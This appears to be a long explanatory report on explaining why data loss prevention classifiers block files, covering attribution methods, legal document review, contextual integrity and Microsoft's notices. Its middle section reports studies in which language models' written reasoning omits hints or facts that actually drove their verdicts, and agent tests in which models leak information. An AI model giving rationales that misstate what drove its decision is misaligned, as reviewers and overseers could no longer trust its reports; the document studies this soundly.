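Those results come from a type of network that larger language models have since replaced, so the figures may not hold for a current DLP classifier, but there's little reason to expect better agreement between methods. Krishna and colleagues found that, on tables of data, disagreement for a neural network was similar to or stronger than for a simple weighted sum. *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* (2024) also reports strong differences between methods on the same text, and examines whether each method favours particular classes of words.

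Koenen and Wright object that the methods mostly measure different things. A plain gradient measures sensitivity to a small change. A gradient multiplied by the input measures a contribution relative to zero, and other methods measure it relative to an average file or a baseline the user chooses. In their simulation, one feature had an average value of 2 and added its own value to the outcome. On average, it contributed about 2 relative to zero but about 0 relative to its own mean. The contribution of the word "confidential" changed in the same way when the baseline changed from an empty file to an average one.

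Sarpong and Commey generalise this argument. They hold that every attribution method depends on choices about absence, baseline, path or neighbourhood, so asking which of two explanations is correct usually has no answer until someone states those choices. They propose a ten-item checklist for reporting these choices. Their survey organises older results, nearly all from before 2025, and adds no new experiments on text classifiers. A DLP vendor could still easily apply its main recommendation by printing "compared with an average outgoing file" or "compared with an empty file" next to the highlighted words.

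This defence explains why two methods can differ and both be right, but it doesn't help a reviewer who gets a list of highlighted words without being told the method or the baseline.

### What attribution can't establish

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) shows that a reviewer who sees a high share for "confidential" can be badly wrong to conclude that the score would fall without it. The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if the shares add up to the difference between the file's score and the baseline's. It is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's share depends only on its own function.

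Suppose a user wants to decide between two descriptions of how a model behaves near one input, such as "raising this feature raises the score" and "raising it lowers the score". Sensitivity and specificity measure how reliably the user detects each behaviour, in the worst case over all the models that fit the descriptions. For any decision based only on a complete and linear attribution,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

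Random guessing would do equally well. The proof works because these methods also depend on the model's behaviour at the baseline, which may be far from the file. For any behaviour near the file and any attribution value, Bilodeau and colleagues can construct a model that has both by changing its behaviour away from the file.

The theorem applies only to flexible classes of models, such as neural networks, but most attribution methods are reliable for linear models like the three-term example. It also assumes inputs that vary continuously or take more than a few values, so it doesn't directly cover a classifier that records only whether a word is present. Finally, it describes the worst case, which real training might rarely produce.

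Bilodeau and colleagues tested that last possibility on networks trained on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, but none of text. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did much better than chance on images.

The same mistake is possible with words that are only present or absent. Suppose a classifier gives a score of 0.9 to any file that contains "price list", "tariff" or both, and 0.1 to every other file. If a file contains both, each term gets a Shapley value of 0.4, yet deleting either term alone leaves the score at 0.9. Martens and Provost's method would correctly return the pair as the only explanation.

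Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what the user needs to know and then querying the model directly, as many times as necessary. In one of their examples, finding out whether a model reacts to small changes in ten continuous features takes about 20,000 queries. But a reviewer who wants to know whether one footer caused a block can find out with one query, by removing the footer and scoring the file again.

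Others defend attribution for more limited purposes. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) treats explanations as signals to use alongside other debugging and validation, and proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more. This would reduce some confusion for practitioners, but two methods can agree and both be unfaithful to the model. Attribution is easier to defend as a source of leads. If the highlighted words in 50 wrongly blocked files all come from the same footer, an administrator has good reason to test whether the footer caused the blocks.

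*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attribution to separate features can fail even for very simple functions when the features are correlated, and it gives a positive result for attribution to groups of features. Krishna and colleagues' image tests are consistent with this. LIME and SHAP, which scored whole regions of a picture, had a rank correlation of 0.90, while two gradient methods that scored single pixels had almost none. Because the methods also differed in other ways, the comparison can't show that the larger units caused the agreement. In a document, the obvious group of words to score is a passage.

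### Finding the passage

The best evidence on explaining a decision by pointing to passages comes from legal document review, where lawyers search a company's files for "responsive" documents, meaning those relevant to a lawsuit or investigation. Mahoney, Gronvall and colleagues (2019), in *A Framework for Explainable Text Classification in Legal Document Review*, used a finished case in which attorneys had labelled 688,294 documents and recorded the text that justified the label for each responsive one. The team trained a linear classifier on whole documents and tested whether it could find those passages in about 24,000 documents.

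They divided each document into overlapping snippets and ranked them in three ways. One method ran the classifier on each snippet alone. Another removed the snippet and measured the proportional drop in the document's score:

(f(d) − f(d without s)) / f(d)

where d is the document and s the snippet. If the score rose, the snippet got zero. The third method multiplied each important word's weight by its value in the document, then ranked snippets by their share of the total.

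| Method, with 50-word snippets | Attorney's passage ranked first | Among the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Score the snippet alone | 33% | 67% |
| Remove the snippet | 33% | 63% |
| Add up keyword weights | 16% | 54% |
| Combine all three scores | 34% | 67% |

These figures cover the documents that the classifier had flagged. With 200-word snippets, the combined method ranked the right passage first 54% of the time, but the reviewer had four times as much to read. The keyword method was at a disadvantage because it used only 100 of the model's 20,000 words, which left many snippets with a score of zero.

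An average document had 39 snippets of 50 words, so a success rate of one in three is well above chance, but it's still too low for a reviewer to release a file after reading only the top snippet. A miss is also hard to interpret. The attorney's passage shows what convinced a person, but the classifier may have relied on something else, in which case the top snippet could accurately show the basis for its decision even if that basis was a bad one. Some documents probably also contained a second relevant passage that the attorney hadn't recorded.

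*Explainable Text Classification in Legal Document Review* (2019) reports that models trained on marked passages found the explanations more often than models trained on whole documents. A likely reason, according to *Explainable Text Classification Techniques in Legal Document Review* (2023), is that most words in a long responsive document have nothing to do with why it's responsive. The 2023 paper also explores ways to do without marked passages, which few companies have for training a DLP classifier.

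Mahoney and colleagues also found that passage scores can reveal documents the classifier missed. They trained a model to search the public emails of Jeb Bush, the former governor of Florida, for those about protecting manatees. One email thread scored 35 out of 100, below the cut-off of 50, but a passage in it opposing speedboat races in manatee habitat scored 87 by itself. The rest of the thread, mostly administrative discussion, scored 3. In the same way, a DLP classifier that scores whole files could miss a confidential paragraph in a long email thread.

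Which methods a company can use depends on its DLP product. LIME, Shapley values and removing words or passages require only a way to score edited copies of a file. Gradients and the test with random weights require the model itself, which vendors rarely share. Finding similar examples requires the training files, which a company has only if it trained the classifier itself. If the product returns only "match" or "no match", as Box's does, a reviewer can still delete a footer and test the file again, but if the result stays the same, they can't tell whether the deletion came close to changing it.

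## Can a language model say why it blocked a file?

Box's detector doesn't give reviewers a score to experiment with, but it displays its reasoning next to the file. A written reason is much easier to read than a table of Shapley values, and a reviewer can quickly check whether it describes the file accurately. It is harder to establish whether that reason is why the model blocked the file, and experiments so far have had mixed results.

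### How a model produces a verdict and a reason

DLP vendors publish little about how their language models work, so the clearest description comes from content moderation. In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models that label content under any written policy the user supplies. According to Mozilla.ai's documentation page, *gpt-oss-safeguard*, the model receives the policy as standing instructions, along with the text to judge. It then writes out some reasoning and ends with either VIOLATION or SAFE, which the software converts into a result.

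A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the instructions, the file and everything the model has already written. Reasoning written before the verdict (called chain of thought) therefore becomes part of the input to the verdict and can change it. A rationale written after the verdict can't have affected it. By then the text already contains the word VIOLATION, and the natural continuation is an argument for a violation, whether or not the reasons given had anything to do with the verdict.

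A company can also restrict the rationale to an exact quotation from the file and a policy clause number, which the model can write before or after the verdict. This removes the model's account of how it weighed the evidence, which a reviewer can't confirm by reading the file, but it doesn't make the rationale more faithful.

Even when a model writes its reasoning before its answer, it may not use that reasoning. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) distinguishes two routes from the prompt to the answer: one through the written reasoning and a shortcut that bypasses it. In its main example, a misleading hint in the prompt changes the answer, but the reasoning stays nearly the same and never mentions the hint.

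Asking for a rationale can also make the verdicts less accurate, as it did in studies cited by *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026). A company that plans to show rationales to reviewers should therefore measure its detector's error rate with rationales switched on.

### Tests with planted hints

Much of this research goes back to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023). *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the earlier paper's tasks, in which models had to choose between two people in a deliberately ambiguous situation, with weak evidence added that could favour either. Social bias influenced some of the choices, but the models could cite the weak evidence to justify them.

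In many later tests, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint added, such as a Stanford professor's supposed opinion or metadata containing an answer. They keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer and check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues ran such tests on models trained to reason at length. Those models acknowledged relying on the hint less than 20% of the time, according to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026).

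Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, got a similar result with three small models. When a hint switched a model's answer, the reasoning left out the hint at least 80% of the time. They argue, however, that leaving something out is different from misreporting it. When they replaced the reasoning in those cases with three dots, the answer changed again in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% in one. Where the answer changed, the model had used its written reasoning, even though it was incomplete.

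METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* reports more encouraging results. METR, which evaluates AI models, gave three models maths problems they couldn't solve, along with clues to the answers, some simple and others requiring several steps to work out. Of the 21,272 runs in which the model needed written reasoning to use the clue, METR found only three where the reasoning plausibly left out both the steps and any mention of the clue. Another model, which read the reasoning but not the clue, detected clue use 99.3% of the time and raised a false alarm in 3.8% of the runs without a clue.

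The DLP case probably resembles METR's simple clues, which the models often used without acknowledging them, because a model can react to the word "Confidential" in a footer without working anything out. METR's detector still caught nearly all uses of simple clues, but an unexplained correct answer to a very hard maths problem is suspicious in itself. A reader has no such reason to suspect a verdict that a price list is confidential pricing.

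### Tests that change the facts

A planted hint is an artificial influence, and newer models may ignore it. Another approach is to change ordinary facts in the input and compare their effect on the answer with the reasons the model gives. In one example, Matton and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 which of two applicants was better qualified to be a nurse. Over 100 runs, it chose the woman 74% of the time. When they swapped the applicants' genders and kept everything else the same, it still chose the woman 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, traits and skills, but never gender.

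For their main tests, they used 30 questions on each of two tasks, collected 50 responses to each version of a question, and calculated two numbers for every fact or "concept" C:

effect(C) = average over edits of D( answers to the edited question ‖ answers to the original )

mentions(C) = share of explanations that give C as a reason

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the edit doesn't change the distribution of answers and grows as the distributions before and after the edit become more different. The faithfulness score is the correlation between effects and mentions, so a score of 1 means the explanations mention facts in proportion to their effects.

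On medical exam questions, GPT-3.5 scored 0.50, GPT-4o 0.34 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.30. These scores are very uncertain because there were so few questions, and Claude's 90% interval runs from 0.01 to 0.59. For one patient, her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answers. A doctor would find nothing false in Claude's explanations, but they never mentioned her mental state and nearly always mentioned her vital signs, which had much less effect.

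Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and asked whether explanations help someone predict what the model will do next. A model judges one record, such as a patient's risk of heart disease, and explains its answer. A second model then predicts the first one's answer for another record that differs in at most two features. It does this once with the explanation and once without. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

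gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

GPT-5.2's explanations raised the accuracy of the predictions from 72.5% to 82.1%, which cut errors by 35%. Every model's explanations helped on average, cutting errors by 11% to 37%. But 5–15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predicting models got the answer wrong after reading them. The explanation was randomly placed before or after the answer, so these averages cover both orders.

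Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one by a different model that had given the same answer. The gain fell by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, for example from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family. They take the difference as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. But the drop was small, so an outsider who knew only the record and the answer could provide most of an explanation's predictive value. The records were short lists of features with yes-or-no answers, so the figures may not apply to a 40-page contract.

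### A true reason that may not be the model's reason

A rationale is checkable if a reviewer can compare it with the file and the policy. It is faithful if it reflects how the model actually reached its decision. A rationale can have either property without the other.

Suppose the procurement analyst's employer replaces its trained classifier with a language model and a written policy. Clause 4 covers negotiated prices and any document marked confidential. The model blocks the supplier's price schedule and gives this rationale: "The footer reads 'Confidential', and clause 4 covers documents marked confidential." The reviewer checks the footer and the clause and finds that the rationale is accurate.

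An administrator then removes parts of the file and runs the detector 20 times on each version. The table shows invented results for two detectors that gave the same rationale.

| Version of the file | Blocks by detector A, out of 20 | Blocks by detector B, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 20 | 20 |
| Footer removed | 20 | 1 |
| Prices removed, footer kept | 2 | 20 |
| Both removed | 0 | 0 |

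Both detectors give the same rationale, which cites the footer. The rationale is true, but it is faithful only for Detector B, which responds to the footer. Detector A responds mainly to the prices.

An appeal needs a rationale that people can check. The reviewer has to decide whether company policy allows this file to go to this supplier, and the footer and clause 4 are relevant to that decision whichever detector blocked the file. A rationale that can't be checked, such as "the overall tone suggests sensitive commercial content", gives the analyst nothing to dispute.

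An administrator needs faithful rationales to debug a detector. If the administrator tells detector A to ignore standard footers, it will still block the same files. The same instruction would stop detector B from blocking public brochures that carry the footer. But detector B also let the price schedule through in 19 of 20 runs without the footer, which is a worse fault. Prices from a supplier that doesn't use footers could leak, and nobody would learn this from the rationales, because the detector writes none for files it fails to flag.

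A reviewer who finds on appeal that the rationale is false still has to check the rest of the file, because the model may have responded to something sensitive that it didn't mention. An accurate rationale can also hide an improper influence. If a detector blocked files more often when they contained foreign names, each rationale might still cite a real footer, just as GPT-3.5 cited the nurses' real skills. A single appeal probably wouldn't reveal this, but testing many files with the names swapped could.

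### Checking a rationale

Software can check a quotation before anyone reads it by searching for the quoted words in the text the detector received. It should also check that any quoted policy clause appears in the policy. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) warns that the models' reasoning can contain invented content, including language that isn't in the policy they were asked to apply. A company can avoid misquotation by numbering the paragraphs, having the model return only a number, and letting the software print that paragraph.

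A genuine quotation can still mislead if it leaves out context. A model could quote "confidential" from "this brochure is not confidential", so the reviewer should see the whole sentence. The verdict can be wrong even when the quotation is genuine. OpenAI tested its gpt-oss-safeguard models with several policies at once for each item, and the larger model got every label right for only 46.3% of items. This is a strict standard, so the error rate under a single policy would probably be lower.

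Repeating the run shows how stable the verdict is, if the detector's settings allow its output to vary. If the model blocks a file in 12 of 20 runs, its long-run block rate could plausibly be between about 40% and 80%, and the original block was partly chance. The rationale then deserves less trust too. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) reports that reasoning was less faithful to the answer when the answer was more uncertain, with rank correlations of 0.33 to 0.80 across the models and datasets it tested. It found no consistent link between faithfulness and whether the answer was correct, so a reviewer who agrees with a block shouldn't assume that the rationale explains it.

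More runs may also bring out a reason that the first rationale omitted. If each run independently has a chance q of mentioning the footer, the chance of at least one mention in k runs is

1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

If each rationale has a 10% chance of mentioning what caused the block, 16 runs give an 81% chance of at least one mention, but the chance per rationale may be close to zero. Zaman and Srivastava found that 16 samples raised the chance of at least one mention to nearly 90% for one small model when the hint was a professor's opinion. When the hint was in metadata or in marks next to the answers, extra samples made little difference for any of the three small models. A confidentiality marking may be more like a metadata hint than a professor's opinion, so its absence from 16 rationales wouldn't rule it out as the cause.

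The most informative check is to edit the cited passage and run the detector again. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) automated this kind of check for unexpected behaviour in ordinary conversations. In one case, the model Gemma misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. The investigating model tested whether the parameter names "max" and "min" were responsible by renaming them "a" and "b", and the error then appeared in 1 of 30. A full investigation used 5 to 15 such experiments and cost about $1–2. The written explanations were often persuasive, but the researchers expected many to be partly wrong and treated only the measured changes as evidence.

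The researchers also tested whether three tools that read a model's internal activity helped another model predict the effect of an edit. None did better than reading the conversation alone. A company that can rerun its detector therefore has little reason to wait for better access to the model's internals.

The edit has to change only one thing. Deleting the page with the footer may also delete some prices, and replacing "Confidential" with "Public" adds new evidence as well as removing the old. The administrator should also test removing the prices and keeping the footer, as in the table, because either one alone may be enough to cause a block.

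## What does a reviewer need to know that the model cannot say?

The methods in the last two sections explain why a detector gave a file its score or label. The reviewer of the procurement analyst's block must decide whether this analyst may send these prices to this supplier for this purpose. Even a perfectly faithful explanation of the score can't settle that, because the answer depends on the supplier, the contract and the purchasing department, and the detector received only the text of the file.

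### Causes and reasons

A cause of the block is anything that pushed the score over the threshold, such as the word "confidential" in the footer. A justifying reason is a fact that supports stopping the transfer under the company's rules, such as a contract that forbids showing these prices to outsiders. A block can be justified even if its cause is a poor one, as when a classifier stops a price schedule from going to a competitor only because of the footer. The analyst's block may have a sensible cause, the prices themselves, but no justification.

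Selbst and Barocas make a similar distinction about whole models in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (2018). They call a model inscrutable if people can't understand its rules even when they can inspect them, and nonintuitive if people understand the rules but can't see why they should hold. Explanation methods deal with inscrutability. People then rely on intuition to decide whether a rule is good, usually without noticing that this is an extra step.

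Intuition works well in some cases. One model had learned that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death, and anyone who knew a little about asthma could see that something was wrong. Asthma patients in the hospital's records did better because they came in earlier and got more intensive care. But Selbst and Barocas point out that if the model had linked survival to skin cancer, even an expert might not have known what to make of it. Similarly, a DLP reviewer can make sense of "unit price" as a highlighted term, but "pallet" could be an accident of the training files or a real pattern in how suppliers write quotes.

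People also accept convincing stories too easily. In a well-known demonstration of LIME, a classifier distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. While writing their article, Selbst and Barocas both remembered this result but disagreed about which animal was in the snow until they looked it up. They suspect that the story would have been just as convincing with the animals swapped.

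Their remedy is to document how people built the model, including the options they rejected and the constraints they worked under. A company could record who chose the training examples for "confidential pricing" and why the threshold is 0.80. Those records would help someone judge the detector, but a reviewer deciding whether to release one file also needs facts about that transfer.

Counterfactual explanations don't provide those facts either. Selbst and Barocas object that people learn from such explanations to work around a decision without asking whether it was justified, which shifts responsibility from the system's designers to the people it affects. The analyst could correctly be told that deleting "confidential" would release the file without anyone having asked whether the supplier is allowed to have the prices.

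### Five facts about a transfer

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity gives a reviewer a way to ask whether sharing information was appropriate. In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), she argues that privacy depends on whether a flow of information suits its context and follows that context's norms of distribution. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)* (2005) gives the example of medicine, where it is appropriate for patients to share details of their physical condition but not their salary.

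*CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) lists the theory's five parameters as the sender, the recipient, the data subject, the type of data and the "transmission principle", meaning the terms on which the information moves. The table applies them to the analyst's upload. In each row, changing one fact would probably make the transfer wrong.

| Fact | The analyst's upload | A change that would probably make it wrong |
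|---|---|---|
| Sender | A procurement analyst acting for the employer | An employee with no role in purchasing |
| Recipient | The supplier, through its own portal | A competing supplier |
| Subject | The supplier that set the prices | A second supplier, whose prices are on another sheet |
| Type of information | Prices that the supplier quoted | The most that the employer is willing to pay |
| Terms of transfer | The contract lets both sides exchange prices to manage orders | The portal shares uploads with resellers, which the contract forbids |

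The classifier would still give the file 0.91 if the sender, the recipient or the terms changed, because the file's text would be the same. Some DLP vendors claim their products consider context, but they may mean something much narrower. In *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale*, the "surrounding context" that helps the detection model is the text around a date or number.

The best argument for releasing the file, though not quite a sufficient one, is that the supplier already has the prices, so sending them back reveals little. *Judging Before Propagation* (2026) gives a language model written instructions for judging flows by these five parameters. The model may use the recipient's history to check whether a new item would complete an improper disclosure, but that history "does not itself authorize the current flow". The analyst might also have added a column that the supplier doesn't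 have, such as a rival's quote or the employer's target price. A company that kept the supplier's original can use software to compare the two files and list every difference.

Someone may still have to explain what the differences mean. *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) discusses bare GPS coordinates, which fall outside the norms of contextual integrity when they appear to have no meaning. Similarly, a reviewer can't judge an unlabelled column of numbers in a price schedule without knowing whether it holds last year's prices or the employer's limits for the next negotiation.

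Applying the theory to prices stretches it, because the passages from Nissenbaum's book quoted by Internet2, a university networking consortium, concern flows of personal information, and a price schedule may contain none. There is some precedent, since Nissenbaum (2007) gives confidentiality rules in law and medicine as examples of norms that depend on context, and a supply contract also sets rules about who may pass on what. But two companies can renegotiate a contract whenever they like, while the norms of medicine don't depend on one agreement. For commercial data, the five parameters are therefore best used as a checklist.

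The checklist doesn't supply the norms. *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (2026) says that social norms are hard to define, and that people who apply contextual integrity often reduce it to legal compliance or to sharing as little as possible. *Position* (2025), a critique of how researchers apply the theory to language models, similarly criticizes studies that only measure leaks of "sensitive" data. It quotes Nissenbaum's rejection of definitions that equate privacy with stopping information from flowing. A DLP rule that blocks every confidential price list equates the two, which produces the analyst's benign positive.

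### Can a language model judge the transfer?

A company could give a language model all five facts and ask whether to release the file. *ContextAdapt* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2026) provides the most encouraging evidence. It tested 12 models on 107 scenarios about honesty, autonomy and confidentiality in medicine, law, finance and national security, and compared their answers with published professional rules. The models' recommended actions scored 95.9% on average, with half marks for hedged answers. They scored 97.9% on confidentiality in finance, the category closest to a price schedule.

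The models' stated reasons were much less reliable. Only 46.1% of responses invoked the right professional framework, and 42.1% appealed to a general principle instead. A model might correctly advise releasing the analyst's file "because the supplier has a legitimate interest", but the reviewer would have no clause or contract to check. The 46.1% figure is uncertain because the graders were three of the 12 models, and their separate estimates ranged from 28.9% to 50.6%. No practising professional independently validated the rules or scenarios.

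Higher stakes also changed some answers when they shouldn't have. In medical scenarios where the duty of confidentiality applied regardless of the stakes, 10 of the 12 models did worse when the stakes were high. Gemma 3 27B fell from 92.5% to 30.0%. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi think models become more willing to disclose information as a situation seems more serious. If so, an employee who writes that a deal will collapse without the file could sway a model that decides appeals, although these scenarios didn't test that.

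Fu and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, ran a test closer to office work. Nine models searched simulated emails, chats and meeting notes, then wrote a message to a colleague or an outsider. Each case normally had four items the recipient needed and four the recipient shouldn't get. The models disclosed at least one of the wrong items in 15.8% to 50.9% of cases. DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest rate, but it also left out nearly half of what the recipients needed.

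The models generally leaked less to outsiders than to colleagues, so they could roughly distinguish insiders from outsiders. They had more trouble with particular combinations of role and information, and might, for example, reveal a walk-away price during a negotiation. Telling GPT-5 to consider the roles of sender and recipient before writing reduced its rate of improper disclosure from 27.8% to 22.1%, but also reduced the share of necessary information it passed on from 93% to 85%. All nine models date from 2025 or earlier.

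Newer models vary widely in how often they leak information. *Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) tested 15 agents that work across a user's messages, calendar and shopping lists, and 12 of them leaked something in more than half of the 117 scenarios. Claude Opus 4.7 leaked in 13.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 98.3%. Goel and Gurevych had searched for scenarios that made other models leak, so they use the rates only to rank agents. In simulated conversations from *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity* (Ebead, Formanek and Leibo, 2026), models gave information to the people entitled to it when they needed it, but also to people who weren't entitled to it.

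Judging someone else's transfer is a different task from writing a message, and may be easier. *IDP-Bench* (2026) cites earlier work in which models often behaved differently when carrying out a task than when answering a direct question. In Fu and colleagues' checks, human annotators agreed with 82.5% to 95% of the "essential" and "sensitive" labels in the test set. But a language model had already rewritten the items whose labels seemed doubtful, and people are more likely to appeal when the right answer is doubtful.

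A company would learn more from a test built on its own data owners' past decisions. *PrivaCI-Bench* (2025) does something similar for privacy law by including real court cases, where the right answer comes from a professional judgment. Training can also help, but *Privacy Conductor* (2026) cautions that a model trained to reason about contextual integrity "still makes the decision".

In all these tests, the researchers also put the relevant facts into the scenario or into simulated records that the model could search. A real supply contract may be in a filing system that the DLP software can't reach, and the purchasing manager may have agreed to the upload by phone. Even a model that applies the rules perfectly would still need someone to tell it about the contract and the call.

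### When the employer and employee want different things

A reviewer might also doubt the explanation. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) argues that after-the-fact explanations are unreliable when the explainer and the affected person have opposing interests. In the paper's standard example, an applicant who has been refused a loan wants grounds to challenge the decision, while the bank wants to give an explanation that provides none.

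A model's explanation cannot account for information the model lacks. If a medical model has a patient's age but no record of smoking, its explanation may attribute a disease to age when smoking caused it. Even for the features it has, a complex model usually has no single true reason for its output. The bank can therefore choose among explanation methods, settings, classifiers and comparison datasets, and all the choices may be defensible. On a credit dataset with 20 features, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 counterfactual explanations for each applicant. The bank could truthfully give each applicant the one that is hardest to contest.

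Koenen and Wright's defence, that the methods measure different things, doesn't help the loan applicant, because it gives the bank a larger number of accurate answers to choose from. An outside examiner can't easily correct for this. To check that the explanations match the model at all, the examiner must run the model on new cases, and with that access it is better to test the decisions directly. Bordt and colleagues studied tables of personal data, not workplaces. Documents probably leave at least as much room to choose between explanations, since Martens and Provost usually found many valid ones for a single page.

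The analyst and the employer mostly want the same thing. The employer needs the supplier to have the right prices, and the security team gains nothing by stopping a legitimate upload. The vendor normally chooses the explanation method, so the security team has little chance to pick a convenient one for a particular employee. (The vendor does have a reason to prefer explanations that make its detector look sensible.)

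The parties' interests diverge if the block could count against someone. An employer considering disciplinary action benefits from highlighted words that make the file look obviously secret. An administrator who wrote a bad rule may prefer an explanation that points to the file. An employee who plans to take a price list to a new job wants to know which words to delete. The argument applies almost in full to a disciplinary case, and the employee can't run the detector to check the explanation. Someone independent of the security team should choose the tests, such as scoring similar files from other departments.

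Explanations can still be useful in ordinary work. Bordt and colleagues accept them for debugging and in other settings where everyone shares a goal, so an administrator can use them to find false positives. Highlights can also help a reviewer find the price table in a 40-page file. The reviewer can then read the table and judge it without trusting the detector.

In *The Algorithmic Explainability 'Bait and Switch'*, Babic and Cohen (2023) also argue that after-the-fact explanations offer little to lawmakers who want transparency. They recommend using models that people can interpret directly where appropriate, and accept that such models may be less accurate. A classifier that adds up word weights would give an employer less room to choose a convenient explanation, but even the full list of weights wouldn't show whether the supplier may receive the file.

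### Two records of the same block

Adding the recipient to a score doesn't solve the problem if the record contains only numbers. *Springdrift* (2026), which describes software for running AI agents, includes the score sheet for an outgoing email the software blocked. Each feature's score is its importance multiplied by the size of the problem. Internal web addresses and system details contribute 20 points each, and tone and "recipient suitability" contribute 12 each. The total is 64 out of 125, or 0.51, just above the rejection threshold of 0.50.

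Recipient suitability has an importance of 4 and a rating of 3. If the rating had been 2, the total would have been 0.48 and the software would not have rejected the email. The sheet doesn't include a reason for the 3, so the sender has nothing specific to dispute.

A statement of reasons gives the rule, the facts and the connection between them. The table compares two invented records of the analyst's block. The second shows how the record might look after a reviewer has completed it.

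| Field | Score and highlighted words | Statement of reasons | Who can fill it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector result | 0.91; threshold 0.80 | The same | System |
| Data category | Confidential pricing | Negotiated prices, all set by the supplier | System proposes; person confirms |
| Evidence in the file | "Unit price", "discount tier", "confidential" | Price table on pages 2–5; no differences from the supplier's original | System finds; person checks |
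| Policy clause | Blank | Clause 4, negotiated prices | System, if an administrator has linked the rule to the clause |
| Recipient | Web address | The supplier, through its customer portal | System gives the address; person confirms who controls it |
| Purpose | Blank | To correct prices on an open order | Sender states; reviewer checks |
| Contract or authority | Blank | Supply agreement, section 9, permits the exchange | Person; system can look it up once recorded |
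| Data owner | Blank | Purchasing department | System, if the company keeps a register |
| Permitted alternative | Blank | Send through the supplier's approved shared folder | Person writes it in advance; system displays it |
| Decision and why | Blocked | Release: the supplier set these prices and the contract allows their return | Person with authority from the data owner |

The system can fill in its own fields when it blocks the file. The others should stay blank unless someone appeals, and then a person needs to complete them. A language model could guess the purpose from the analyst's recent emails, but the reviewer might mistake a fluent guess for something the analyst had said. The analyst's own statement is also only a claim, which the reviewer can check against the open order.

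Software can check authorisation only after someone has recorded it. *APPA* (2026), which tests controls on what AI agents may send, includes a task in which an agent emails contract terms to a client. If the policy requires clearance, the agent must first log a ticket. The software can confirm that the ticket exists, but because the agent created it, the ticket doesn't show that anyone else approved the email. For a supplier upload, the recorded approval should come from the data owner or someone they have authorised, and it should name the data and recipient it covers.

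Which alternative to permit depends on why the user is sending the data. Masking the sensitive values might be enough for an AI prompt, but a supplier can't use a schedule with the prices removed to correct an order.

An employer can also write a misleading statement of reasons, for example by citing clause 4 and leaving out section 9 of the contract. But the contract exists outside the model, so the analyst can find section 9 and show it to the reviewer. If the contract field is blank, the reviewer knows to ask the purchasing department before deciding.

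## What are employees and reviewers told, and how much should they be told?

The analyst's employer could collect every fact in that statement of reasons and still show the analyst almost none of them. What people learn about a block depends on the DLP product's notices and screens, and on what the employer chooses to put in them.

### What the blocked person sees

Microsoft's product has two main kinds of notice. A policy tip is a short message inside the program the employee is using, such as a bar above the recipients of an email. A notification email arrives separately. Microsoft's *Send email notifications and show policy tips for DLP policies* gives the default tip for a blocked email as "Your email conflicts with a policy in your organization." The default notification adds only that the message didn't reach all its recipients. An employee can't tell from either one which policy caused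 the block or what in the email matched it.

Administrators can write better text, within limits. A policy tip is plain text of up to 256 characters and is the same for everyone who triggers the rule. A notification email can have up to 5,120 characters and include fields that the software fills in for each case, such as the file name, the recipients, the rule and the matched conditions. If a pattern matched, the email can also show the type of data and the redacted values. Microsoft lists 17 fields and describes none of them as containing a trained classifier's score or the words that raised that score. It offers the customised email only for Exchange, SharePoint and OneDrive, so the analyst would not get one for an upload from a computer to a supplier's portal.

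The new version of Outlook can show a pop-up dialog instead of a bar. According to Microsoft's *Data loss prevention policy tip reference for new Outlook for Windows*, the dialog holds up to 800 characters and three fields that vary with the email: the recipients that matched the rule, the file's sensitivity label and the names of the attachments. An administrator has to write the text in a structured file and can provide it in up to ten languages. Office 365 for IT Pros' *New Outlook Gets Smarter DLP* (2026) warns that the file can be difficult to write for people who don't know the format. The list of recipients is probably the most useful field, because it lets the sender notice when Outlook has filled in the wrong person's address and correct it without involving anyone else.

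It is unclear whether new Outlook shows a tip when a trained classifier matches an email. Microsoft's introduction to the feature mentions "advanced classifiers", but its list of supported conditions includes patterns, labels, senders and recipients, not trained classifiers. Microsoft acknowledges that classic Outlook shows no tip for policies aimed at certain kinds of user group, although the software still enforces those policies. An employee covered by one could get no warning while writing an email that is then blocked.

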